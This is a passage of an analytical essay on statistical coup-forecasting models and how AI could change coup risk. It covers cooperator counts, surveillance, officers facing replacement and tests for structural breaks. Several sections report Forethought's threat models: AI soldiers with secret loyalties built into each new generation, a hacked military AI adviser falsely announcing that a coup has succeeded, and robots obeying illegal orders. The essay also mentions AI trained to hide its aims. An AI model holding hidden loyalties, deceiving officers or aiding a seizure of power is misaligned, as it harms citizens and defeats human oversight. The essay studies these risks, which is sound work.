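Suppose that coup attempts rise in proportion to S and that people are more willing to cooperate when the economy is doing badly:

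ln p = a − b · growth

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a sets people's general willingness, and b is how strongly each of them responds to growth. (The formula applies only where it keeps p below 1.) Since ln S is n times ln p,

ln S = n·a − n·b · growth

A researcher who relates the logarithm of the attempt rate to growth will find a coefficient of −n·b, where b is how strongly each person responds to growth and n is the number of people a plotter needs, which depends on how the state organises force. The researcher can estimate only their product from the record of attempts. A strong growth effect could therefore mean that a plotter needs many people who each respond weakly, or a few who each respond strongly.

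If a recession lowers growth by four percentage points and raises p from 0.6 to 0.7, b is about 0.039 per point of growth. The growth coefficient is then −0.19 if a plotter needs five people and −0.08 if the plotter needs two, even though each person responds to the recession in the same way in both cases.

| Required cooperators (n) | S in an ordinary year (p = 0.6) | S in a recession (p = 0.7) | Recession multiplies S by |
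|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.168 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With n = 0, the plotter needs nobody, and growth does not help predict coups. As n falls from five to zero, the risk rises and the relative effect of a recession shrinks, so a forecaster using an old model would get both wrong. Suppose the yearly chance of an attempt is half of S. With five cooperators, it is 3.9 percent in an ordinary year and 8.4 percent in a recession. If n falls to two, the chances rise to 18 and 24.5 percent, but a model fitted to the earlier years would still give 3.9 and 8.4.

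Whether the recession effect shrinks or grows also depends on the scale used to measure it. The logit coefficient would fall by about half, from 0.82 to 0.39, but a recession would add 6.5 percentage points of risk instead of 4.5. The effect disappears on every scale only as n falls towards zero. So a smaller coefficient would not mean that a government could worry less about recessions.

Rankings can reverse as well. Suppose a plotter needs five people in a country in recession (p = 0.7, n = 5) and two in another country in an ordinary year (p = 0.6, n = 2). A model that uses only growth ranks the first country as more dangerous, but S is 0.168 there and 0.36 in the second. AUROC would probably drop if n fell only in some countries, but it would not change if n fell everywhere at once.

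Recruiting people is also risky, because any of them may report the plot. Let d be the chance that an approach to one person exposes it. Then

S = (p(1 − d))^n

With d = 0.3, p = 0.6 and n = 5, S falls from 0.078 to 0.013, about a sixth of its earlier value. With n = 2, it falls only by half, from 0.36 to 0.18. Informers and surveillance are therefore a much better defence against plots that need many people than against those that need few. To bring S for the two-person plot down to 0.078, the five-person plot's value without any detection, a government would have to catch more than half of all approaches.

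Detection lowers risk but doesn't change the growth coefficient, as long as d doesn't depend on growth. At n = 5, a recession still multiplies S by 2.2. A forecaster who checked only the growth coefficient could therefore miss a large change in surveillance. AI could plausibly alter n, p and d together, and the growth coefficient alone would not show which had changed.

### Where the model is too simple

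The model assumes that officers choose independently, as in a secret ballot, and that the plotter needs all of them. Choulis and colleagues describe Singh's comparison of three views of coups: as battles that the stronger side wins, as elections in which officers back the side they prefer, and as coordination games in which they back whoever they expect to win. Singh's evidence favours the last. If he is right, officers' choices are closely linked, and the model's assumption of independence is wrong.

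A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that half the time all the officers follow one shared belief, so they all cooperate with probability p or all refuse, and half the time they decide independently. Then

S = 0.5·p + 0.5·p^n

With n = 5, S is 0.34 in an ordinary year and 0.43 in a recession, a ratio of 1.28. With n = 2, it is 0.48 and 0.60, a ratio of 1.24. Reducing n from 5 to 2 therefore raises the risk by about 40%, compared with more than fourfold in the p^n model, and barely changes the relative effect of a recession. The p^n model is thus close to an upper limit on how much n can matter when officers watch each other. It fits tasks that each need a particular person's active help better than it fits the many officers who only have to stand aside.

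Leaders also choose n, perhaps in response to the same recession. Suppose a leader sees the recession coming and divides the army further, so that a plotter needs seven people instead of five. S in the recession is then 0.7^7, or 0.082, barely above the 0.078 of an ordinary year. A researcher would find almost no link between growth and coups, even though every officer had become more willing to join one. If the leader instead behaves as Sudduth expects and divides the army less to avoid provoking it, n might fall to four. S would then be 0.24, and a recession would seem to triple the risk, even though the officers' b is the same in both cases.

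The assumption that attempts rise in proportion to S also fits some of the evidence badly. Powell estimates that counterbalancing cuts an attempt's chance of success by almost half, which under this assumption should make attempts rarer, but neither Powell nor De Bruin finds that it does. This may be because, as De Bruin argues in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), rival forces can anger the regular army enough to provoke new attempts while making them harder to carry out. A leader who raises n may therefore also raise p, and the two effects on attempts can cancel out.

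Armoured vehicles let an army keep its strength with fewer soldiers, so they offer a rough historical check on the idea that armies with fewer people have more coups. Choulis and colleagues counted armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers in armies around the world from 1979 to 2019. After allowing for income and military spending, the yearly risk of a coup attempt is 3.5 percent at the lowest level and 1.8 percent at the third quartile. Their explanation is that officers hesitate to start a fight between two armoured factions because it would be so destructive, which means a worse C in the plotter's calculation.

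Tanks are also easy to see coming and hard to move through a city. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, civilians blocked the gates of bases and many tanks never got out. A tank replaces some soldiers, but its crew and their commander still decide whose orders to follow. An army can therefore have far fewer soldiers without reducing n, the number of people whose agreement a plotter needs.

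## Which of those choices could AI change?

If an AI system drove a tank, the crew would have no say in where it went, which would probably make coups easier. If the system only read the crew's messages, they would still have a say, but joining a plot would be riskier, which would probably make coups harder. Either change could make a model built on past coups wrong.

### Four ways a coup model could fail

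The case closest to Lucas's own is one in which the same people make different choices. Suppose a government begins to search officers' messages with AI. The officers keep their posts, pay and grievances, but each now thinks a plot is more likely to be discovered. A model fitted to earlier years would then overstate the risk of a coup. Its coefficient on economic growth could also be wrong if fear of discovery deters officers more in some years than in others.

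AI may instead replace the people whose choices the model summarised. If software runs the capital's telephone and data networks, plotters no longer need the technicians who used to run them, so a recession's effect on those technicians' loyalty no longer matters. Even if the remaining officers behaved as before, the old coefficients would mislead, because plotters would need fewer people to agree (a lower n in the p^n model) and the coefficients describe the earlier, larger group.

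A model can also fail because a predictor takes a value that no country has had before. A rich country that kept its military budget but replaced 19 of every 20 soldiers with AI systems would spend 20 times as much per remaining soldier. Suppose a logit model puts the country's coup risk at 2 percent before the change and, based on past data, cuts the odds by a fifth for each doubling of spending per soldier. (These numbers are invented.) The forecast would drop to 0.8 percent. A random forest has no branch for spending that high, so it would treat the country like the highest spender in its data and might leave the forecast at 2 percent. No past case can show which forecast is better. A combination of values can also be new, even if each value is familiar. Fast growth has usually come with plenty of jobs, but AI might bring fast growth and mass unemployment together.

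Finally, power may change hands in a way that the data do not count as a coup. When Powell and Thyne built their list, they removed 52 events in which leaders seized powers that the constitution denied them, and 18 attacks by foreign governments or mercenaries. Their updated list still covers only attempts from within the state to unseat its head. It would therefore omit a head of state who used AI to abolish parliament. It would probably also omit the head of an AI company who overthrew a government, so a model that predicted neither event could still score perfectly.

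### The people a plotter might no longer need

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make coups easier. The paper, published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, planning and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. It describes three dangers, each relevant to a choice that researchers take for granted when they run coup regressions.

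One danger is an AI workforce that answers to a single leader. In one of their scenarios, an army buys AI-controlled robots during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when they conflict. In some situations, the robots will then carry out an illegal order that soldiers might have refused.

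Higher pay can make soldiers less likely to obey a plotter, but it has no such effect on robots. If robots replaced most soldiers, military spending might therefore be a much weaker predictor of coup risk.

Obedience also matters after a coup. Davidson recalls on AXRP that soldiers who had seized power in Ghana eventually gave it back because of widespread discontent. If AI could do the work of people who stopped cooperating, later coup leaders might be able to keep power. This would raise B, the plotters' gain from success, more than S, the chance of success, because Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful once the plotters have held power for seven days.

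AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive might order a company's internal AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into the next, until an army bought a system that had it. Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their aims, although Forethought judged in April 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover.

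If AI soldiers had secret loyalties, they would undermine a leader's strategy of setting rival forces against the army. De Bruin thinks human soldiers resist coups because they fear demotion, but AI soldiers would not have that motive. If two rival forces bought their AI from the same developer, both might secretly serve the same person or group. A researcher would then still count two forces, even though they no longer checked each other.

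The third danger is that a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves. Secretly building a private army used to be close to impossible, because it took many workers a long time and any of them could reveal the plan. It also took willing engineers, hackers and planners. A plotter with exclusive access to AI that did this work would need none of them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next AI system.

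Exclusive access could also sway officers whom AI has not replaced. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser. A few officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The other officers believe the plotters have won, so they give way. This is the Lucas critique in its original form, because the officers are the same people and only their expectations have changed.

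Powell and Thyne's definition would leave out several of Forethought's scenarios:

| Forethought's scenario | Would it count as a coup attempt? |
|---|---|
| The head of a government AI project has robots surround the White House and takes over as head of state | Yes |
| Officers hack the army's AI adviser and install an interim government | Yes |
| A president hacks the army's AI systems, imposes martial law and disbands the legislature | No, because the head of state stays in office |
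| A head of state uses AI to win elections and weaken opponents, then dissolves the legislature | No, for the same reason |
| A company's chief executive attacks officials with tiny drones and takes power | Probably not, because the plotter is outside the state |

The company case could count as a coup attempt if officials led the plot and the company only helped. Even a perfect forecast of coup attempts would give no warning of the other two cases at the bottom of the table.

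### How soon could plotters do without people?

Forethought's argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when its report came out. Forethought acknowledged broad disagreement about when such AI would arrive, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. AI may take longer to take over physical work than office work. Forethought cited a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but added that robots needed much more technical progress before they could match people at every task.

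A plotter could act before robots had replaced the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Even cutting the required cooperators from five to four raises the chance of success from 7.8 to 13 percent in the p^n model with p = 0.6. That increase would be smaller if, as Singh found, officers mostly follow one another.

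AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objected that companies that make fighter planes have never used them to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no such case either, and explained that the companies would need soldiers to operate the weapons and that several suppliers would have to collude. AI could weaken both obstacles if weapons no longer needed crews and one developer's AI designed most of them. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on two things that have not happened, and Davidson himself calls a company coup more speculative because there is so little precedent. Private companies have occasionally arranged coups in poor countries, as American fruit companies did, but they relied on local soldiers.

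Filan also asked why other people would not use powerful AI to stop the plotters. Forethought agrees that a coup would remain hard if everyone had access to similar systems. The danger therefore depends heavily on how unequal access becomes. Forethought expects access to become more unequal because training costs are rising and a company whose AI can do AI research might pull far ahead of its competitors.

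A plotter would also have to trust the AI systems. Davidson concedes that a president who knew an AI system was unreliable would be unwise to give it control of an army. Until plotters trust these systems, they might keep human supporters in reserve, and n would fall more slowly than the technology allows. Overconfident plotters would give up human supporters too early, and some of their coups would fail. Coup attempts might then become more common while their success rate dropped.

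### Surveillance and elite plots

Leaders already in power can use AI too, and they often control the police, the army and the budget to buy it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government has to avoid antagonising its own security forces too much, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. If AI took over much of their work, the government would have less to fear from them, so coups would become rarer and leaders would have less reason to show restraint.

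Surveillance used to require many people. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites a figure of one secret police spy for every 66 citizens in East Germany. A dictator had to win and keep these people's loyalty. With digital tools, a small group of officials can watch a whole population. The leader then needs fewer people to cooperate, and a plotter has fewer informers to recruit or bribe.

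Frantz and her co-authors studied the effects of digital repression in dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. They built an index from experts' ratings of six practices, including monitoring social media, filtering the internet and shutting it down. They compared each dictatorship with itself over time, allowing for its population, its technical capacity and its leader's time in office. When the index rose by one unit (a bit more than one standard deviation), the chance of a protest the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 percent.

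The evidence on survival is weaker. In an average year, just under 4 percent of the dictatorships collapsed. Those that scored one unit higher on the index had a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower, but this result was not statistically significant when the researchers used other standard methods. When a dictatorship increased its own digital repression, its risk of collapse did not clearly change. With only 41 collapses in the data, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

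Frantz and colleagues did not test coups separately, and they had few to study. Coups brought down about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9 percent, or roughly four, of those that fell from 2001 to 2017. Digital repression spread over the same years, but that alone doesn't show that it prevented coups.

Their results may still matter for coup models. In Dorsch and Maarek's account, elites remove a leader after a recession because they fear a revolution. If digital repression makes protest less likely, elites have less to fear, and the link between recessions and coups should weaken. Frantz and colleagues also found that torture and political killings increased when dictatorships stepped up digital repression. In a coup model where repression predicts a higher risk, that increase would raise the forecast for a government that had bought surveillance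 tools, even if the tools had made plotting harder.

Yoo and Moon (2025) argue in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* that most research on digital repression has focused on the public, even though insiders oust most authoritarian leaders. They study how autocrats use online disinformation against rivals in the elite.

Martínez Pérez (2026), in *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, comes closest to the choices that matter for coups. The study follows 65 authoritarian countries from 2000 to 2023. As AI surveillance such as facial recognition and predictive policing spread within a country, the ruling coalition tended to become smaller, elites more united around the ruler, and power more personal. Martínez Pérez argues that insiders who know they are being watched hide their opinions and talk less to each other, which makes it harder for them to organise. The study measures changes in parties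 and coalitions, not coups, and rulers who were already gathering power may have been quicker to buy surveillance.

If Martínez Pérez is right, coalition size could become a misleading predictor of coups. A model that links smaller coalitions to higher risk, as *Coups* does, would forecast more coups as surveillance shrinks a large coalition. But the coalition would be shrinking because its members could no longer organise against the leader, which should make coups less likely.

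Surveillance may also create new grievances. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2021) compared Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times. The surveillance led to more targeted arrests, and local governments then provided fewer public goods. A government that can pick out its opponents has less reason to keep everyone else content. In the p^n model, surveillance might raise both d, the chance that an approach exposes the plot, and p, people's willingness to join, so its combined effect on coups could go either way.

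The protection may also wear off. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue from Chinese evidence that people get used to surveillance and revise their view of how risky disobedience is. If officers do the same, a forecaster who measured the effect in the first few years would predict too few coups later.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, doubt that AI has given established autocracies anything like total control. Recorded dissent in China has kept rising despite surveillance, and large protests against pandemic lockdowns took place in 2022. They acknowledge that there might have been even more dissent without surveillance. They also stress that China's control still depends on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and police stations, all staffed by people.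 This is evidence that AI has not yet made people unnecessary, but it is a poor guide to plots among officers, whom a government can watch far more closely than a whole population.

They expect AI to matter more in countries that never had such a network of people and can now buy surveillance as a package. Myanmar's military rulers are obvious customers, and governments in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia are also interested. So ready-made surveillance may reach many coup-prone countries before AI soldiers do. In that case, AI might first lower the base rate of coups there and later raise it.

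Surveillance could also reduce the number of recorded coups without reducing plotting. Powell and Thyne's list of coups leaves out 167 reported events with no open challenge to the leader, mostly plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. For example, it omits an alleged plot for which Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000. If AI helped governments make such arrests earlier, fewer plots would become recorded attempts.

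### AI systems that refuse

An AI system that replaces a soldier or a clerk doesn't have to obey every order. Forethought recommends that developers train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, and that contracts with governments include similar rules. Developers already publish "model specs", which describe how their systems should behave, and use them in training. In April 2025, Forethought noted that the existing rules had not been written with coups in mind.

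Such rules are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim the law is on their side, and an AI system might not know enough to judge. A plotter could also divide the work into tasks that look harmless, such as finding a weakness in a computer network, which is the first step in repairing it as well as in attacking it. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep logs and look for suspicious patterns across many sessions, in addition to training their systems to refuse.

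Suppose a plotter needs two people, each willing with probability 0.6, and an AI system that complies with probability r. Then

S = 0.6² · r

If r is 0.2, the chance of success is 7.2 percent, almost the same as for the plot that needed five people, so a forecaster might miss the change. But a recession that raised each person's willingness to 0.7 would now multiply S by only about 1.4, instead of 2.2. And if the next version of the AI system complied with probability 0.9, S would rise to 32 percent with growth, income and every other predictor unchanged.

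Officers' attitudes to coups usually change slowly, through training, promotion and experience. But a developer can change how an AI system responds to unlawful orders with each new release, on purpose or by accident, so a coefficient estimated under one release may not hold under the next. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects safeguards to help, because governments can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on their own, and because some people would attempt a coup only if they came across an easy opportunity.

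Copies of an AI system also tend to respond alike, unlike a group of people. A thousand copies may all comply with an order or all refuse it, whereas soldiers might make many different decisions. Needing the cooperation of a thousand copies is therefore closer to needing one person's cooperation than a thousand people's.

Forethought recommends that armies use several independent AI developers, but whether this helps depends on how many of the systems a plotter needs. Suppose three suppliers' systems each have an independent 20 percent chance of complying with the plotter. If the plotter needs all three, the chance of getting them is 0.8 percent. If any one is enough, the chance is 49 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single supplier. More suppliers make a coup harder only if the systems that refuse can block it. By Davidson's reasoning, systems that do nothing in a crisis would not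 be much of an obstacle.

### What armed forces have handed over so far

The clearest public figures on military use of AI come from the United States. The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, had 80,000 users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users six months later (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By September 2026, more than two million people had used it in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million of its users were "power users" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

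These numbers measure how quickly a large military organisation can adopt AI, not how much authority it has handed over. One use is drafting reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A person who drafts a report with AI can still refuse an unlawful order, so this use hardly changes n. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT in August for unclassified work, after months of security testing. Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal at the same time (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), so the Pentagon doesn't depend on one supplier for this work.

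A task force in the US Army's cyber command has gone further and "mapped out" a whole team of AI agents, including the network analysts, to protect networks, as DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Such a team would replace people whose cooperation a plotter might want, since a coup is easier if the plotters control military communications. But the team is only a plan, and human commanders could still oversee the agents.

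All of this concerns one country, where coups have not been common. Armies and civil services in countries with many past coups may adopt AI at a different pace and for different work. In any case, a coup forecaster would learn less from the number of users than from which tasks AI can complete without anyone's consent. An army might give every clerk a chatbot without changing n, while automating one command centre might reduce it.

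### Officers who expect to be replaced

Officers could react to AI before the army installs it. Suppose an officer values the job at 1 for each year that it lasts. Joining a coup is worth 12 to the officer if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. If the two outcomes are equally likely, joining is worth 3.5 on average. An officer who expects to serve another ten years values the job at 10 and would lose by joining. Now suppose the government announces that AI will take over the officer's work in three years. The job is now worth only 3, so the officer would gain by joining.

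The announcement also changes how the officer responds to a recession. Suppose a recession lowers the value of the job by 30 percent:

| Years the officer expects to keep the job | Value in an ordinary year | Value in a recession | Does the officer join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 2.8 | Only in a recession |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | Yes, with or without a recession |

A recession makes no difference to the officer's choice with ten years left, determines it with four, and makes no difference again with three. As replacement came closer, a researcher might therefore see the growth coefficient strengthen and then weaken before the army used any AI. The government could prevent some of this by compensating the officers. In the three-year case, a pension worth 1 in an ordinary year would be enough to keep the officer out of the plot.

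Past coup-proofing is a partial parallel. De Bruin found that creating a new rival force can itself provoke a coup attempt. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also assumes that the army may retaliate when a dictator splits the armed forces, and argues that whether it does depends partly on timing. An AI system that takes over officers' work could threaten them at least as much as a rival force does. A leader who knew this might introduce the system gradually, or describe it as help with paperwork, and officers might then notice the threat too late to act.

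Other officers would have a reason to wait. A commander who expects to control the new systems might need five cooperators today but only two in a few years. In the p^n model, this would raise the chance of success from 8 to 36 percent, so an ambitious commander whose position was secure would do better to postpone the coup. If most potential plotters were in this position, coups would become rarer before AI arrived and more common afterwards. A forecaster who retrained a model during the quiet years would then get estimates showing that the risk was falling.

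## Have instability models failed before, and could a test catch the next break?

The best-documented case of a forecasting model losing accuracy concerns political instability, a broader outcome than coups. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates et al., 2010) presented a model that used only four predictors to identify countries about to become unstable, two years ahead, with over 80 percent accuracy. Goldstone's team built it for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth et al., 2019) reported that the model had lost much of that accuracy on newer data.

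### The 2010 model

Goldstone and colleagues counted three kinds of event as instability: civil wars, mass killings by governments, and "adverse regime changes", such as the collapse of a central government or a sharp move from democracy towards authoritarian rule. This definition includes a bloodless coup against an elected government, but generally not a failed coup or one in which one general replaces another, because the political regime stays much the same. So the model's record is only indirect evidence about coup models.

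The team matched each of 117 onsets of instability with three stable cases from the same region and year. For an African country that became unstable in 1969, for example, they drew three African countries that had stayed calm from 1965 to 1971 and compared all four as they were in 1967. They tried many predictors and kept the few that best separated the two groups.

Four variables remained in the model: the type of political regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Income, inflation, ethnic diversity and oil exports added nothing significant. The riskiest regimes were partial democracies with factionalism, where elections are competitive but polarised blocs refuse to compromise. Their odds of instability were about 37 times those of full autocracies.

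The final test simulated an analyst using the model from 1994 on. The analyst estimates the coefficients from data up to 1994, then ranks countries by their risk for 1995, using their 1993 values. Each year the analyst adds the new data, re-estimates the coefficients and ranks countries for the following year, ending with 2004. From 1995 to 2004, 21 stable countries became unstable, and the model had placed 18 of them (85.7 percent) in the top fifth of the ranking. A random ranking would have placed about four there. The top fifth also contained 233 country-years in which no instability began, so about 7 percent of the warnings came true.

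### The retest

When Bowlsby and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2005–14, the top fifth contained only 35.3 percent of the onsets, which fits 6 out of 17. A random ranking would do at least that well about one time in ten.

They also calculated the model's AUROC for a moving decade. One scores the ranking over ten years, moves the ten-year window forward, and scores it again, which gives a curve instead of a single number. If the relations between predictors and instability were constant, the curve would be roughly flat apart from noise. It varied substantially, and its peak was 1995–2004, the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. (Neighbouring windows share most of their years, so the curve contains far fewer independent readings than it has points.)

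Luck is unlikely to explain all of the fall from 18 of 21 to 6 of 17. If the true hit rate were the same in both decades, a gap that large would arise only about once in 500 times. That figure somewhat overstates the case against luck, because the comparison starts from the model's best decade.

Bowlsby and colleagues also found that none of the model's core variables was statistically significant in 2005–14. This sounds more damning than it is. An estimate usually counts as significant when it is about twice its standard error, and standard errors grow as events become scarcer. With 17 onsets instead of 117, they would be about 2.6 times as large (the square root of 117/17). Suppose every relation had stayed exactly as it was:

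| Predictor | Estimate divided by its standard error, 117 onsets | Expected with 17 onsets and no change |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Infant mortality | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Conflict in four or more neighbours | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| State discrimination | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Using every stable country-year for comparison, instead of three per onset, would raise the figures in the last column by about 15 percent. Discrimination and conflict among neighbours would still usually miss the threshold, and infant mortality would be borderline. The result for factionalism is the informative one, because factionalism was by far the strongest predictor in the original model and should have remained significant if nothing had changed.

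### Changed relations or an overfitted model?

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 do not fully explain the decline in the model's score. This unusual wave could have ruined the score by itself, because it broke out in autocracies, which the model rated as fairly safe. The researchers concluded that the drivers of instability change over time, and they found similar problems in two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict. They also cite Lucas's earlier work on inflation and output, so they knew that economists had met the problem before.

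But a model can also fail on new data because it was never as good as it looked. When researchers try many predictors on few events, some predictors will fit by chance, and the model will then do worse on new cases even if the world stays the same. The 2010 model was at risk of this problem, called overfitting. In the test for 1995–2004, the imagined analyst re-estimated the coefficients each year but used four predictors that the researchers had chosen with data up to 2003, so only four of the 21 onsets were new to the researchers. The model put three of those four in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to be conclusive.

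Overfitting cannot easily explain the whole curve, though. The researchers chose their predictors using data from 1955 onwards, so overfitting should have inflated the model's accuracy in the earlier decades about as much as in 1995–2004. If the model did clearly worse in those decades too, something besides overfitting was making its accuracy vary.

Baillie, Howe and colleagues offer the strongest evidence on the other side in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (2021). They used the task force's own list of instability events and only three predictors: regime type, infant mortality and years since the last instability. They chose the predictors using forecasts made in 1975–1999, then tested the model on 2000–2015, refitting it each year to the latest 16 or 17 years of data. Their measure was precision averaged over the possible cut-offs, on which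 guessing would score about 0.02.

For forecasts one year ahead, the score fell from 0.108 to 0.078. That was within the range they had expected, 0.04 to 0.18, so they concluded that their model was not overfitted and that many earlier ones probably were. But the range is so wide that the score could have fallen by more than half and stayed within it. The test period also includes 2000–2004, part of the decade when the 2010 model did best. Their comparison with a lasso, which used about 11 predictors, gave mixed results. The lasso scored only 0.038 for one year ahead, which is consistent with overfitting, but matched the simple model for two years ahead.

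Their choice of a short training period suggests that the relations in the data may change over time. More data should normally improve a model, but they found no clear gain from going back more than about 16 years. Perhaps the older cases reflected relations that no longer held, or perhaps three coefficients simply need no more data than that. They do not report the coefficients, because these depend on the year of the forecast. Their model held up while they kept refitting it, and Lucas also credited refitting for the good record of economic forecasters.

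Some of the relationships behind the 2010 model probably weakened, and overfitting probably made the fall in its performance look steeper. Nobody has shown how much each contributed.

### Forecasts that held up better

One of the two other models that Bowlsby and colleagues criticised has since been re-examined. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* forecast which countries would have internal armed conflict. In the original test, on 2007–09, its AUROC was 0.937. When any probability above 30 percent counted as a prediction of conflict, it correctly predicted 79 percent of conflicts and gave false alarms in 8.5 percent of peaceful cases.

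Members of the same research team compared the forecasts with what happened in 2010–18 and judged them "reasonably accurate" (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk 2021, *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*). *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk 2021), their summary for general readers, reports that with the 30 percent threshold the model caught nearly 70 percent of wars, with false alarms in 3.5 percent of cases. Both rates were lower than in the original test, which is what happens when a model's probabilities are lower overall. The drop doesn't show that the model got worse at ranking cases by risk.

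This is a better record than the 2010 instability model had over similar years, but the task was easier. The forecasts covered ongoing wars as well as new ones, and a country at war this year is likely to be at war next year. The model mostly separated countries that have wars from countries that don't, and was worse at predicting when a war would start. It missed the wars in Libya and Syria, and according to Hegre and colleagues it also failed to predict some broader regional shifts. Those regional failures matter most to a forecaster worried about AI, because they involve conditions changing across many countries at once.

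The evidence is more reassuring for short-term forecasts. Hegre (2020) reports that ViEWS, an early-warning system for political violence in Africa, published forecasts for July 2018 to December 2019 that did well compared with its earlier tests on 2015–17. Eighteen months is too short to learn much about slow change, but the result is consistent with Lucas's view that such models are most reliable over the near future.

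Some forecasters let their models' coefficients change over time. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022) fits a separate model to each country and allows predictors to enter and leave. A predictor's effect tends to last several months, but effects also vary over time and sometimes vanish. The paper attributes this variation to changes in the causes of conflict. The variation is weak evidence of such changes, because a method that selects predictors from noisy data will drop some by chance.

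### Signs of change in the coup models

The IMF's coup model gave high risk to nearly all the countries that had coups in 2020–22, and its average forecast rose from 2020, roughly as coups did. This is some evidence that the patterns in past coups still held.

Cebotari and colleagues also report that unstable economies, weak policies and poverty accounted for much of the estimated risk in the 1970s to 1990s. Over the last two decades, better policies and steadier economies have mostly lowered the estimated risk relative to the long-run average, while political instability has continued to raise it and now accounts for a larger share.

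These results don't prove that the causes of coups have changed, because they come from one fixed model. Suppose that each ten points of inflation above the average adds half a percentage point to a country's coup risk. Inflation 40 points above average then adds two percentage points. If inflation falls to the average, it adds nothing, even though the coefficient is the same. Much of the shift that Cebotari and colleagues found could have happened this way, as high inflation and extreme poverty became less common.

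Their second result bears more directly on the relations. When they refitted the model on 2000–2019 alone, so that it could learn new relations, the time since the last coup replaced the share of elderly people as the most important predictor, and political instability moved up the ranking. But a predictor's importance depends on how much it varies as well as on its effect, so it can drop in the ranking merely because countries have become more alike. The shorter period also has only about 60 coups, compared with 293 in the full sample. And the World Bank's measure of political stability begins in 1996, so the model had to fill in the earlier decades. The measure might therefore have looked more important after 2000 even if instability had always mattered equally.

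The level of coup risk has changed much more visibly than the coefficients. Coup attempts averaged 12 a year in the 1960s and three a year in the 2010s, before the wave of coups in and around the Sahel. Ward and Beger distrusted their own forecast of about five attempts for 2017 because they had trained their models largely on years with five to ten attempts, and there had been only two to four a year since 2001. In the simple logit model, the intercept *a* had fallen and their estimate of it was still too high.

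Ward and Beger did not know why coups had become rarer, but they suspected the internet and social media. These make it easier to coordinate a coup but also easier to suppress one, because governments can usually control communications and appeal directly to the public. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Erdoğan reached the country through a video call to a television channel. If Ward and Beger are right, a new technology has already shifted the base rate of coups once, and forecasters noticed years later and could not say what had caused the shift.

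### How tests for a structural break work

Economists have developed formal tests for a structural break, a lasting change in a model's parameters at some date. The oldest in common use is the one that Gregory Chow published in 1960, for a break at a known date. For a coup model the steps are as follows. Fit the logit model to the whole period and note L, the probability that the fitted model gives to the coups and quiet years that actually occurred. Split the data at the suspected date and fit the model separately to each part. Then calculate

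LR = 2 · (ln L₁ + ln L₂ − ln L)

where L₁ and L₂ are the values for the two parts. Two models always fit at least as well as one, so LR is never negative. If a and b did not change, LR would exceed 6 only about 5 percent of the time, so a larger value is evidence of a break.

No one knows when AI would cause a break. A researcher could test every year and report the one with the largest value, but the largest of many values will often exceed 6 by luck. In 1993 Donald Andrews calculated how large the maximum must be to count as evidence of a break. For a search over the middle 70 percent of the period, the threshold for two parameters is nearly 12. The test therefore needs a considerably larger break, or richer data, when the date is unknown.

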